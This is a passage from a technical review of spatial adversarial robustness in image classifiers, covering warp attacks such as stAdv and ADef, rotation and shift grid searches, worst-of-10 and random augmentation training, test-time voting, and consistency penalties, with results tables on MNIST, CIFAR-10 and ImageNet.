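For example, if m is −2 and the sum in the denominator is 8, each pixel moves by a quarter of its D(p), and the predicted change in m is 8/4 = 2. ADef computes a displacement field this way for several rival labels and uses the field whose largest displacement is smallest.

Warps also concentrate on edges under the formula. In a patch of plain sky the image has no slope, so D(p) is zero and the pixel doesn't move. To keep the warp from tearing the picture at the edges, ADef smooths the field with a Gaussian filter and rescales it so that the predicted change in m stays the same.

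Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. Their attack, ADef, fooled two ordinary MNIST networks on more than 99% of the images they had classified correctly. On ImageNet, it fooled an Inception-v3 on 98.9% and a ResNet-101 on 99.8%. In the successful ImageNet attacks, the largest displacement of any pixel averaged about 0.6 pixels. Requiring smoother warps made the attack less successful, and its success rate on Inception-v3 fell to 67.5% with a smoothing filter whose standard deviation was 8 pixels.

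### Why gradients work here

Both attacks follow gradients, a method that did little better than a single random guess for rotations and shifts of photographs. One likely reason these attacks succeed, suggested by Engstrom and colleagues, is that local maxima are less of an obstacle when an attack can adjust two parameters per pixel than when it can adjust only three in total, as with rotations and shifts.

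The warps are also much smaller than the rotations. If a source point moves by half a pixel, the interpolated colour changes almost in proportion to the movement, so the gradient at the start still predicts the effect well. ADef needed only about four rounds per ImageNet image, which suggests that its linear predictions were fairly accurate. Both attacks, like ManiFool, also stop near the first label change they reach. Because warps differ from rotations in all these ways, the success of the warps doesn't show which difference matters most.

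Warps still seem harder to optimize than pixel noise. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, so they used 30 gradient steps for each training warp but only 10 for each noise pattern.

### Whether people notice the warps

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers original photographs side by side with warped versions. Workers saw each pair for two seconds, then chose the more realistic image. They chose the warped one in 47.01% of trials, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally realistic.

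A realistic picture can still differ visibly from the original. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) removed the time limit and asked whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. People judged the stAdv image to be the same in 50.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% when the two images were identical. The study used only ten photographs, but it suggests that people often notice the warp if they have time to look.

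Warps aren't always less visible than noise. LPIPS measures visual difference by comparing a neural network's internal responses to two images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi found that it agreed well with human judgements across seven kinds of attack. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, Aydin and colleagues measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.021 for successful stAdv images. The distance was 0.118 for noise from projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step search that Mądry and colleagues used for training. But it was only 0.006 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that causes an error.

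### Warps against noise-trained networks

To test whether training against pixel noise helps, Xiao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacked them with stAdv and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They generated the training noise in three ways: by taking a single gradient step, by computing some of the noise on other networks, and by running PGD. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

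| Network | Training | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Ordinary | – | 99.56% |
| ResNet-32 | One-step noise | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| ResNet-32 | Noise from several networks | 10.3% | 36.89% |
| ResNet-32 | PGD noise | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | Ordinary | – | 98.84% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | One-step noise | 7.61% | 31.66% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | Noise from several networks | 8.43% | 29.56% |
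| Wide ResNet-34 | PGD noise | 13.90% | 31.6% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize that stAdv succeeds far more often than the pixel attack on defended networks. But the table also shows that PGD training gave partial protection against warps, cutting stAdv's success rate by half on the smaller network and by two thirds on the larger one.

Their gain is harder to measure because stAdv sets no fixed limit on the size of the warp. When a network is harder to fool, the attack can bend the picture further and incur a larger penalty. The warps that fooled the PGD-trained ResNet-32 may be larger than those that fooled the ordinary one, in which case the percentages understate the protection. Lowering λ would also allow larger warps and probably raise the attack's success rate. The human study can't rule out this problem, since it used ImageNet-style photographs and not the CIFAR-10 images that fooled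 noise-trained networks.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* that λ, which balances misclassification against smoothness, may need different values for different datasets, so it is a poor measure of how far the picture has moved. They replaced the smoothness penalty with a hard limit on how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ, but tested it only on ordinary networks.

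The Carlini-Wagner column is doubtful too. PGD searches more thoroughly than a single gradient step, so PGD-trained networks should resist pixel noise better, yet in the table they do worse. Perhaps the success rates include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Engstrom and colleagues tested a similar noise-trained network that misclassified 19.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, close to the 21.4% in the table. If the table does count such images, the pixel attack caused very few additional errors and may not have been running at full strength.

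Aydin and colleagues, who wrote their own version of stAdv, found the opposite order. On a PGD-trained ResNet-50, stAdv succeeded on 27% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 68%. Whether warps fool noise-trained networks more often than pixel attacks do therefore depends on the set-up. In both studies, stAdv fooled the PGD-trained networks on more than a quarter of the images, but much less often than it fooled ordinary networks.

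Alaifari and colleagues' results look even better for noise training. When they trained their two MNIST networks on PGD noise of up to 0.3, ADef's success rate fell from over 99% to 6.67% on the first and 20.35% on the second. Training on ADef's own warps helped less, leaving success rates of 54.16% and 45.07%. They consider only the network with the 6.67% rate truly robust to ADef, and they call for similar tests on ImageNet before drawing conclusions. Xiao and colleagues had tested stAdv, which has no 3-pixel limit, on a network with the same design as the second, also trained on PGD noise of up to 0.3, and it succeeded on 28.13% of images.

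### Rotations and shifts against noise-trained networks

Engstrom and colleagues avoided the problem of unlimited warps by running a grid search over a fixed range of rotations and shifts. They compared standard networks with networks trained on L∞ noise. The table gives accuracy, so lower numbers mean more damage.

| Network | Natural | Gradient search | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
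|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.65% | 81.23% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.21% | 33.24% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, noise training reduced the grid accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. Shifts caused most of the drop. The noise-trained network was about as accurate as the standard one under the worst rotation, but under the worst shift of up to 3 pixels its accuracy was 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard network.

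On CIFAR-10, noise training raised grid accuracy slightly, from 2.80% to 6.02%, but there was no gain when shifts and rotations were tested separately. This is partly because the noise-trained network makes more mistakes on untransformed images. Among the images each network classified correctly without any transformation, noise training made almost no difference. The worst rotation left 26% correct for the noise-trained network and 27% for the standard one, and the worst shift left 74% and 71%, respectively.

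The gradient search would have given the wrong answer on both datasets. On MNIST, it made the noise-trained network look slightly more robust than the standard one, but the grid search showed that the noise-trained network was far less robust. On CIFAR-10, it found many more errors in the noise-trained network than in the standard one, which made noise training look very harmful. Noise training may have smoothed the loss surface enough to make gradients useful, though Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

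The MNIST results also suggest that ADef's low success rates understate how often these networks fail. A shift of 3 pixels to one side stays within ADef's limit on how far a pixel can move, and on a black background a warp can reproduce it almost exactly. Shifts alone fooled Engstrom and colleagues' noise-trained network on about 65% of test images, while ADef fooled similar networks on at most 20.35%, despite allowing far more kinds of movement. The networks were not identical, and the grid of shifts also included diagonal ones of up to 4.2 pixels, but the gap is so wide that ADef probably missed many warps within its limit. Its 6.67% is therefore better read as a minimum failure rate than as a measure of robustness.

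### Noise on top of a rotation

If noise and movement exploit different weaknesses, an attacker who uses both should do more damage than one who uses either alone. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by combining PGD noise with rotations and shifts. For each noise limit, they searched the grid for the transformation that did the most damage together with the noise. The accuracy losses from the two attacks roughly added up.

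Suppose a network has 90% accuracy, noise alone reduces it to 70%, and movement alone reduces it to 60%. If both attacks fool the same images, combining them leaves accuracy near 60%. If their losses add up, combining them reduces accuracy to 40%.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise and robustness to movement are largely independent. The result of combining noise and movement supports this less directly than it may seem. A small rotation can bring an image close to being misclassified, and a little noise can then cause the error, even though the network would have withstood either change alone. The total loss of accuracy could therefore look additive even if noise and movement tended to cause errors on the same images. The comparison of standard and noise-trained networks is better evidence for independence, at least on CIFAR-10, where training against one hardly changed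 robustness to the other. On MNIST, the two kinds of robustness seem to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues later found that combining warps with noise also helps an attacker who must use the same flow field and noise pattern for every image. Against GoogLeNet, an ordinary ImageNet network, noise of up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 succeeded on 90.6% of images. Adding a slight warp raised this to 97.8%.

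### Warps with a fixed limit

Kang and colleagues designed Elastic, a warp attack with the fixed limit that stAdv lacks. It chooses a displacement of at most ε in each direction for every pixel, then smooths the displacements with a Gaussian filter. Increasing ε shows how large a warp a network can withstand. They ran their tests on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

One ResNet-50 was trained on very strong L2 noise, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255. It held up well against small warps from the Elastic attack, but its accuracy collapsed under large ones. Testing at only one warp size could therefore have made the network look either robust or fragile. The attack had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error at all, so the network may be weaker than these accuracies suggest.

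To summarize such results, Kang and colleagues add up a network's accuracy at six attack sizes, divide by the best total achieved by training on that attack, and multiply by 100. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained on the attack. Training on L2 attacks substantially improved the score against the Elastic attack, which agrees with the partial protection suggested by Xiao and colleagues' figures.

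More noise in training did not always help. An ordinary network scored an average of 14.0 across six attacks that the networks had not trained on. L∞ training raised the average to 42.3 with noise of up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, but only to 31.8 with noise of up to 32. L2 training raised it to 50.7. Elastic is just one of the six attacks, which also include simulated fog and snow, so the average is only indirect evidence about movement. The lower score with stronger L∞ noise does suggest that networks trained on such noise specialize in it.

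Laidlaw and colleagues used a stricter test on ImageNet-100, in which a network had to classify an image correctly under each of five attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise, changes to the compressed JPEG data, recolouring and stAdv's warps. An L∞-trained network passed on 0.5% of images and an L2-trained one on 12.3%. The protection from noise training can therefore be narrow, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the warps, because an image misclassified only under recolouring also failed the test.

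## Worst-of-k training and random augmentation, 2017 to 2021

Training against pixel noise does little to make a model robust to rotations, so the obvious alternative is to train on rotated and shifted pictures. Engstrom and colleagues tried both random augmentation and worst-of-10 training, which searches for a bad transformation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random augmentation alone produced most of the gain in grid accuracy, and the search added about ten points on CIFAR-10. The search seems to have added twenty points on ImageNet, but that comparison is probably unfair.

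### The training step

One step of worst-of-10 training runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. For each image, draw ten combinations of angle and shifts, uniformly from the transformation set.
3. Apply all ten to the image, run the network on each version and compute the losses.
4. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

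With one draw instead of ten, step 4 has nothing to choose from, and the procedure becomes random augmentation.

Ten draws rarely include the worst transformation in the whole set. On average, the highest of ten random losses is at about the 91st percentile of an image's losses. But training uses each image many times. The group's code, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, trains by default for 80,000 steps of 128 images, or about 205 passes through the 50,000 training images. In a single pass, ten draws have a 9.6% chance of including one of the worst 1% of transformations for a given image. Over 205 passes, the network therefore trains on such a transformation about 20 times per image, compared with about twice under random augmentation.

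### Ten draws against 775

Ordinary training runs the network forward once per image to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient. Worst-of-10 training needs ten forward passes but only one backward pass, because it computes no gradient for the nine discarded versions of the image. If forward and backward passes take equally long, training with k draws takes (k + 1)/2 times as long as ordinary training. For ten draws that is 5.5 times as long, close to the sixfold slowdown that Engstrom and colleagues report.

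By the same count, training with the 775-point grid would take 388 times as long as standard training, so a one-day run would take more than a year. On CIFAR-10, the default schedule would need 7.9 billion forward passes for the grid, compared with 102 million for ten draws. A backward pass often takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which would lower the slowdown to a factor of 4 for ten draws and 259 for the grid, but grid training would still be impractical for most purposes. Engstrom and colleagues therefore ruled out grid-search training and treated worst-of-10 as a coarse approximation of it.

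### What the networks gained

Engstrom and colleagues trained each kind of network on two ranges of rotations and shifts. The normal range matches the test. The wide range extends rotations from 30 to 40 degrees and shifts from 3 to 4 pixels (24 to 32 on ImageNet). The table lists natural accuracy first and grid accuracy second.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.31% / 26.02% | 92.62% / 2.80% | 75.96% / 31.42% |
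| Random augmentation | 99.53% / 95.79% | 90.02% / 58.90% | 65.96% / 32.90% |
| Random augmentation, wide range | 99.34% / 96.95% | 88.83% / 61.69% | 66.19% / 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.48% / 97.32% | 91.34% / 69.17% | 76.14% / 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wide range | 99.42% / 97.88% | 91.00% / 71.15% | 74.64% / 50.23% |

On MNIST, training with one random transformation per image makes models almost fully robust. On CIFAR-10, it provides 56 of the 66 points that worst-of-10 training gains over standard training. Compared with random augmentation, worst-of-10 training reduced the number of images misclassified under at least one transformation in the grid by 36% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet. By this measure, the extra search seems about equally useful on all three datasets.

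The search also improved accuracy on a single random transformation, from 90.92% to 92.35% on CIFAR-10. This is a little surprising, since random augmentation trains the network on just such transformations. The network may learn more per step from harder examples. Finding them also takes more computation, and the published comparison includes no randomly augmented network trained six times as long, so the larger computing budget could explain some of the advantage.

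The best of these CIFAR-10 networks still misclassifies 29% of test images under at least one transformation in the range. Engstrom and colleagues expected better searches during training to help further. Yang and colleagues later added a penalty to augmented or adversarial training, which cut the remaining error on CIFAR-10 by a relative 20%.

### Training on a wider range than the test

Training on the wide range raised grid accuracy in both MNIST and both CIFAR-10 comparisons, by up to 2.8 points, even though only 42% of random draws from the wide range fall inside the tested range.

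The gain probably comes from the edges of the range. A network trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees gets many examples on either side of 10 degrees but none beyond 30. The grid includes many combinations in which the angle and both shifts are close to their limits, where training examples are scarcest. The separate tests for shifts and rotations fit this account. On CIFAR-10, widening the range for worst-of-10 training changed accuracy only slightly under the worst shift (from 83.01% to 82.15%) and the worst rotation (from 81.82% to 82.25%), but raised accuracy under the worst combination by two points.

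On ImageNet, the wide range raised the augmented network's score by one point but lowered the worst-of-10 network's by 2.5 points. The worst-of-10 network also lost 1.5 points of natural accuracy, perhaps because it had too little capacity or training time to cover the additional range. A moderately wider range is worth trying, but these results aren't enough to assume that it will help on large photographs.

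### Random crops already do part of the work

The standard networks were already trained with some spatial transformations. Their training on CIFAR-10 included random shifts of up to 4 pixels. On ImageNet it included random crops, which cut out a rectangle of random size and position and rescale it to the network's input size. Such a crop shifts the image and changes its scale.

To see how much this contributed, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks without it.

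| Network | Natural | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, no crops | 90.34% | 46.07% | 18.34% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, no crops | 70.81% | 45.17% | 34.17% | 16.52% |

Removing crops from training nearly halved grid accuracy on ImageNet. Lower natural accuracy explains only part of this drop. Of the images each network classified correctly without any transformation, the network trained with crops classified 41% correctly under every transformation in the grid, compared with 23% for the network trained without them.

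Training with crops, which never rotate a picture, raised accuracy under the worst rotation by eleven points on ImageNet. A network that has seen objects in many positions and sizes may depend less on exact details, which rotation also disturbs. Researchers who report the benefit of rotation training should say whether the baseline used crops, because its grid accuracy can differ by a factor of two with and without them.

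### What fills the empty corners

Rotating a square image by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty, so how the empty area is filled can matter a good deal. Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training networks on augmented images with black filling, mirror filling, or a random choice between the two for each image.

| Filling in training | Natural | Grid, black filling | Grid, mirror filling |
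|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.25% | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirror | 92.25% | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Both | 91.80% | 56.95% | 52.60% |

(The standard network scored 8.08% on this black-filled grid, compared with 2.80% in the main experiments, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

The object moves in the same way in both tests and only the filler pixels differ, but the network trained with black filling lost 19 points when the filling changed, and the one trained with mirror filling lost 12. Mixing the two fillings removes most of this loss but lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Tilting a real camera produces neither kind of border, because more of the scene comes into view, so high grid accuracy with one artificial filling may overstate how well a network handles tilted photographs.

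Filling also affects accuracy on untransformed pictures. With black filling, the augmented network did slightly worse on original test images (90.25%) than on randomly moved ones (91.09%). With mirror filling, it did better on the originals (92.25% against 91.05%). The lower accuracy on originals with black filling may arise because they lack the black corners present in almost all the training images.

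### Why did augmentation hurt on ImageNet?

Random augmentation lowered natural accuracy on ImageNet from 75.96% to 65.96%. Natural accuracy was 76.14% with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten transformations from the same range and trains on the hardest. The augmented network was also less accurate than the worst-of-10 network on single random transformations (68.60% against 73.19%), even though it had trained on exactly those. The two networks seem to have differed in something besides the search for harder examples.

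The main suspected cause is cropping, though this is an inference from the numbers and the code. The augmented network's training may have used random transformations instead of random crops, when it should have used both. Engstrom and colleagues write that they applied the random rotations and shifts "on top of standard data augmentation", but the built-in augmentation in the CIFAR-10 code only flips pictures from left to right. To get ordinary crops, MadryLab instructs users to run the spatial search with a single random try, shifts of up to 2 pixels and no rotation. A user who sets the same search to rotate pictures by up to 30 degrees therefore loses the separate crop.

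Replacing random crops with shifts would matter little on CIFAR-10, where shifts of up to 3 pixels have almost the same effect. On ImageNet, random crops also change the size of objects, which shifts of up to 24 pixels don't do.

The accuracies under the worst shift also suggest that the augmented ImageNet network trained without crops. It scored 45.72%, close to the 45.17% of the network without crops. The worst-of-10 network scored 61.18%, close to the 60.42% of the standard network with crops. If the augmented network had trained on both crops and additional shifts, it would be hard to explain why it scored about 15 points lower than the standard network with crops.

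There are reasons for doubt. The ImageNet code is in a separate repository, and the CIFAR-10 instructions don't describe how the ImageNet networks were trained. The augmented network also no longer matches the no-crop network when each picture sits on a larger black canvas. It scored 45.33% under the worst shift there, while the no-crop network scored only 8.87%, so the match in the main test could be partly a coincidence. Removing crops alone also lowered natural accuracy by only five points, half of the loss.

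Black corners might account for some of the other half. The augmented ImageNet network correctly labelled 70.27% of randomly shifted pictures but only 65.96% of the originals, the same pattern as on CIFAR-10 with black filling. But on the black canvas, even untransformed pictures have a black border. Accuracy was still lower on those pictures (64.60%) than on randomly transformed ones (67.75%), so some other difference between training and test images must be involved.

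If the augmented network did train without crops, its grid accuracy of 32.90% should be compared with the no-crop network's 16.52%. Augmentation then roughly doubled grid accuracy on ImageNet, although the main table suggests that it had almost no effect. Part of worst-of-10 training's 20-point lead would also come from cropping. The 10-point lead on CIFAR-10 is more trustworthy, since switching between the two methods in the released code can be done by changing only the number of random tries.

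### The case for a single draw

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang argue that training doesn't need to search for the worst transformation of each image. They tested 24 transformations in five groups. Eight were geometric, such as rotation, shear and changes of perspective, and the others added noise, blurred the image, changed its brightness or contrast, or simulated weather. They hypothesized that because these transformations have so few parameters, a network can generalize from one random transformation per image.

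On ten classes of ImageNet, an 18-layer network trained with a single draw had similar accuracy to one trained with worst-of-10, both on ordinary images and under attack, and its training took a sixth of the computation. Against rotations, single-draw training raised accuracy under attack from 50% to 82.7%.

This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results, where ten draws beat one by ten points. The test probably explains much of the difference. Sehwag and colleagues attacked each image with the worst of 50 random transformations. If 2% of the possible transformations make the network misclassify an image, 50 draws find an error 64% of the time. If only 1 in 775 does, they find one 6% of the time. A search during training should remove these rare failures, but a random test mostly misses them. The effect can be large. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network kept 79.92% accuracy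 under worst-of-10 but only 58.92% on the grid.

Sehwag and colleagues also made the comparison only on the ten-class set, which is easier than full ImageNet. Their result supports single draws as a first step that takes little compute, but it doesn't show that the search is useless for someone who cares about the worst case.

They then used single draws to train one network against all 24 transformations. For each image, training picks one transformation at random and applies it with random settings. On full ImageNet, this raised a 50-layer network's accuracy under attack, averaged over the 24 transformations, from 21.4% to 50.0%, and its natural accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%. Both gains are relative to a network trained with no augmentation, not even crops, so anyone whose training already includes crops should expect smaller gains. An attacker who could choose among all 24 transformations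 for each image would also push accuracy below 50.0%, because that figure is an average over separate attacks.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the goals of robustness to each of the 24 transformations don't conflict. Their results support this for noise and blur, but for geometric transformations, training on all 24 does seem to reduce the gain. Networks that each trained on only the geometric transformation used in the test gained 27.8 points on average, while the network trained on all 24 gained 21.0. That network trains on each transformation in only one of every 24 steps, so longer training might close the gap.

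On full ImageNet, a network trained on one geometric transformation gained about 10 points against the other geometric ones. Training on a transformation from one group, such as rotation, did not help against those from another, such as fog, with an average change of −0.25 points.

### Voting over random transformations

Most transformations don't fool the network, even on images where a few do. Engstrom and colleagues used this at test time by making ten copies of the input image, which an attacker may already have transformed, and randomly rotating each copy by up to 15 degrees and shifting it by up to 5% of the image size. The network labels all ten copies, and the most common label is the prediction.

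Suppose the network labels each version correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least six of the ten votes are right is then 97%. With a probability of 0.4 it is only 17%. Voting therefore rescues images that sit in a small pocket of errors, and it gives up on images for which most nearby versions fail. (In practice the wrong votes may split between several labels, so the correct one can win with fewer than six.)

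The table gives grid accuracy without and with voting.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% → 18.80% | 2.82% → 7.85% | 31.42% → 40.21% |
| Random augmentation | 95.79% → 95.32% | 58.90% → 69.65% | 32.90% → 44.46% |
| Random augmentation, wide range | 96.95% → 97.65% | 61.69% → 76.54% | 33.86% → 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% → 96.95% | 69.17% → 77.33% | 52.76% → 56.45% |
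| Worst-of-10, wide range | 97.88% → 98.47% | 71.15% → 81.52% | 50.23% → 56.23% |

Networks trained on the wide range benefit more from voting in every comparison. If the attacker rotates a picture by 30 degrees and voting rotates it by up to 15 more, the network has to classify pictures rotated by up to 45 degrees. Training on rotations of up to 40 degrees covers nearly all of these. On MNIST, voting slightly hurts the networks trained on the normal range and slightly helps those trained on the wide range.

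Voting also changes natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the standard network's accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%, because it replaces one upright image with ten tilted ones, which that network often misclassifies. It raised the worst-of-10 network's accuracy from 91.34% to 93.38%, above the standard network's accuracy without voting. On ImageNet, voting lowered the worst-of-10 network's accuracy by about a percentage point but raised the augmented network's from 65.96% to 72.44%.

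Voting requires ten runs of the network for every picture it classifies, whereas worst-of-10 adds time only during training. For a classifier that handles millions of pictures, the extra computation at classification may matter more than the extra training time. The two methods can partly substitute for each other. On CIFAR-10, wide-range augmentation with voting reached 76.54%, compared with 71.15% for the best worst-of-10 network without voting. On ImageNet, the figures were 46.98% and 52.76%, respectively.

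A more recent method averages features inside the network instead of counting labels. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by a few whole pixels in every direction, compute the network's features for each copy, realign the features and average them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way give 49 copies. The method is meant to defend against pixel noise. Noise that an attacker has tuned to one exact position should affect each shifted copy differently, and if these effects are uncorrelated, averaging over N copies reduces the noise's overall effect by a factor of about √N.

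For an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network that had already trained against pixel noise, the method raised accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack from 46.37% to 55.17%, and natural accuracy barely changed. Averaging the network's final outputs over augmented copies, which is closer to voting, gave 51.65%. When the attacker knew all the shifts and computed gradients through every copy, the method's accuracy was 52.39%, so roughly a third of the gain depended on the attacker not knowing the shifts. Lao and colleagues show that small movements at test time can reduce the effect of pixel noise, but shifting the features back doesn't undo a rotation, which tilts all 49 copies by the same angle.

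## Consistency penalties and equivariant networks, from 2019

Worst-of-10 training uses one transformed copy of each image at a time, and its loss doesn't compare that copy with the original. Yang and colleagues also search for a bad transformation, but they then penalize the network if its predictions for the transformed image differ from those for the original. On CIFAR-10, adding this consistency penalty to random augmentation raised grid accuracy slightly more than adding a search did. Ordinary networks trained with the penalty also did at least as well as networks with rotational symmetry built in.

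### Penalizing disagreement

Let x′ be the transformed copy of an image x. Training minimizes the average of

L(w, x, y) + λ · R(x, x′)

L is the usual classification loss, R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. The classification loss can also use x′ in place of x, or both images. Yang and colleagues mainly compare two penalties:

squared distance: R = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

KL divergence: R = Σ p′c · log(p′c / pc)

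Here f(x) is the list of raw class scores, and pc and p′c are the probabilities that the network gives class c for x and x′. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for the upright picture and 0.6 for the tilted one. The KL penalty is then 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If both probabilities were 0.6, or both 0.1, the penalty would be zero. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so only the classification loss stops the network from giving every picture the same answer.

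The squared distance also penalizes changes that hardly affect the prediction. If the two scores go from (10, 0) to (13, 0), the first class has a probability of almost 1 both times and the KL penalty is close to zero, but the squared distance is 9.

The search can select the transformation with the largest penalty or the one with the highest classification loss. Researchers call selection by classification loss, combined with the squared distance, adversarial logit pairing. The formula also covers plain worst-case training. If R is the loss on x′ minus the loss on x, and λ is 1, the two losses on x cancel and only the loss on x′ remains.

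### Why the ideal classifier is invariant

Yang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. They assume that every image belongs to exactly one family, which contains a picture and its small rotations and shifts. A classifier is invariant if it gives the same output for all images in a family. The worst-case loss for an image is the highest loss on any member of its family. They prove that if the available classifiers include every invariant one, then every classifier that minimizes the average worst-case loss is invariant.

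The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the best classifier gives several different outputs within one family, and call the set of these outputs A. Every image in the family has the same worst case, the output in A with the highest loss, so the family's average loss is

E [ max over a ∈ A of ℓ(a, Y) ] ≥ max over a ∈ A of E [ ℓ(a, Y) ] ≥ min over all a of E [ ℓ(a, Y) ]

where ℓ(a, Y) is the loss of output a when the label is Y. The first inequality holds because choosing the worst output separately for each label gives at least as high a loss as choosing one output for all labels. Now replace every output in the family with the single output a* that has the lowest average loss. The family's loss falls to the quantity on the right. If a* is the only best output, the fall is strict, because A contains at least one other output and that output has a higher average loss. The original classifier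 was therefore not the best.

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the worst-case loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, whichever picture in the family is the input. The higher probability on the upright picture does not reduce this loss, but giving both pictures 0.9 would reduce it to 0.11.

The theorem also shows that restricting training to invariant classifiers does not increase worst-case loss. An invariant classifier has the same loss on every member of a family, so its ordinary and worst-case losses are equal, and minimizing one minimizes the other. A second theorem, on natural accuracy, builds on this result.

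These results assume unlimited data and a perfect minimizer. They also assume that the families don't overlap, but in training the search covers 30 degrees either side of each picture, so the ranges around two differently tilted copies do overap. Plain worst-case training has the same ideal solution, so the theorem doesn't explain why adding a penalty should improve on it. Any improvement has to come from limited data, an imperfect search or imperfect optimization. Yang and colleagues point to optimization, since training a neural network may end far from the true minimum.

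### What the penalty and the search each add

The table gives grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-32, averaged over five training runs.

| Choice of transformation | No penalty | Squared distance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.29% | 71.60% | 73.50% |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17% | 77.06% | 77.47% |
| Spatial PGD | 69.74% | 77.80% | 78.93% |

(The penalized networks differ in whether the classification loss used the original images, the transformed ones or both. This usually changed the result by less than half a point.)

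Starting from random augmentation, the KL penalty alone adds 15 points and the worst-of-10 search alone adds 13. Together they add 19, so their gains partly overlap, and once the penalty is in place, searching through ten transformations improves on a single draw by only four points. Increasing the search from ten draws to twenty raised grid accuracy only from 77.34% to 77.52% with the KL penalty and the classification loss on original images, and from 75.90% to 76.78% with adversarial logit pairing, while training took roughly three times as long.

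A single draw with the KL penalty reached 73.50%, which is perhaps the most useful result in practice. It is higher than worst-of-10 without a penalty, and it takes two forward and two backward passes per image instead of ten forward and one backward. It is also a little surprising, because the classification loss in that version used only the original images. The network learned to classify rotated images only because the penalty pushed its predictions for them to match its predictions for the originals.

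The penalties also improved grid accuracy on the other two datasets. On SVHN, the KL penalty raised it from 82.60% to 90.69% with a single draw and from 90.35% to 92.71% with worst-of-10. On CIFAR-100, adversarial logit pairing raised it from 35.93% to 49.30%, when the networks with and without the penalty both used worst-of-10 and trained on original and transformed images together.

Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which biases the comparison in favor of the penalized networks. Their results were selected from several test results, while the networks without a penalty had no λ to tune. The bias is probably small compared with the gains of 6 to 15 points, because the standard error of an accuracy near 75% on 10,000 test images is only about 0.4 points, and the penalized networks stayed ahead over a wide range of λ. But it is large enough to make the ranking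 of the penalties doubtful, since KL beats the squared distance by only 0.4 points under worst-of-10.

Yang and colleagues suggest that KL does better because it is an upper bound on the squared distance between two sets of probabilities, and so restricts the network more. But their definitions apply the squared distance to raw scores, not probabilities, so this explanation doesn't quite fit. Tuning λ separately for each penalty should also cancel out much of any difference in strictness.

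It is less clear what the penalty changes inside the network. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper complained that it barely discusses why the penalty works, and asked why there was no test on a larger dataset such as ImageNet. The finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered the accuracy of a worst-of-10 network with adversarial logit pairing by 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 and 2.5 points for two networks without a penalty. The penalty may therefore remove some of the narrow patches of error between grid points.

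### Smaller gains in later tests

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared six penalties in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* and found a much smaller benefit. They trained a ResNet-18 on upright CIFAR-10 pictures and copies rotated by 60 degrees, then counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Augmentation alone gave 49.0%. Adding the squared-distance penalty raised this to 51.1%, but the KL penalty lowered it to 46.6%, with large differences between runs.

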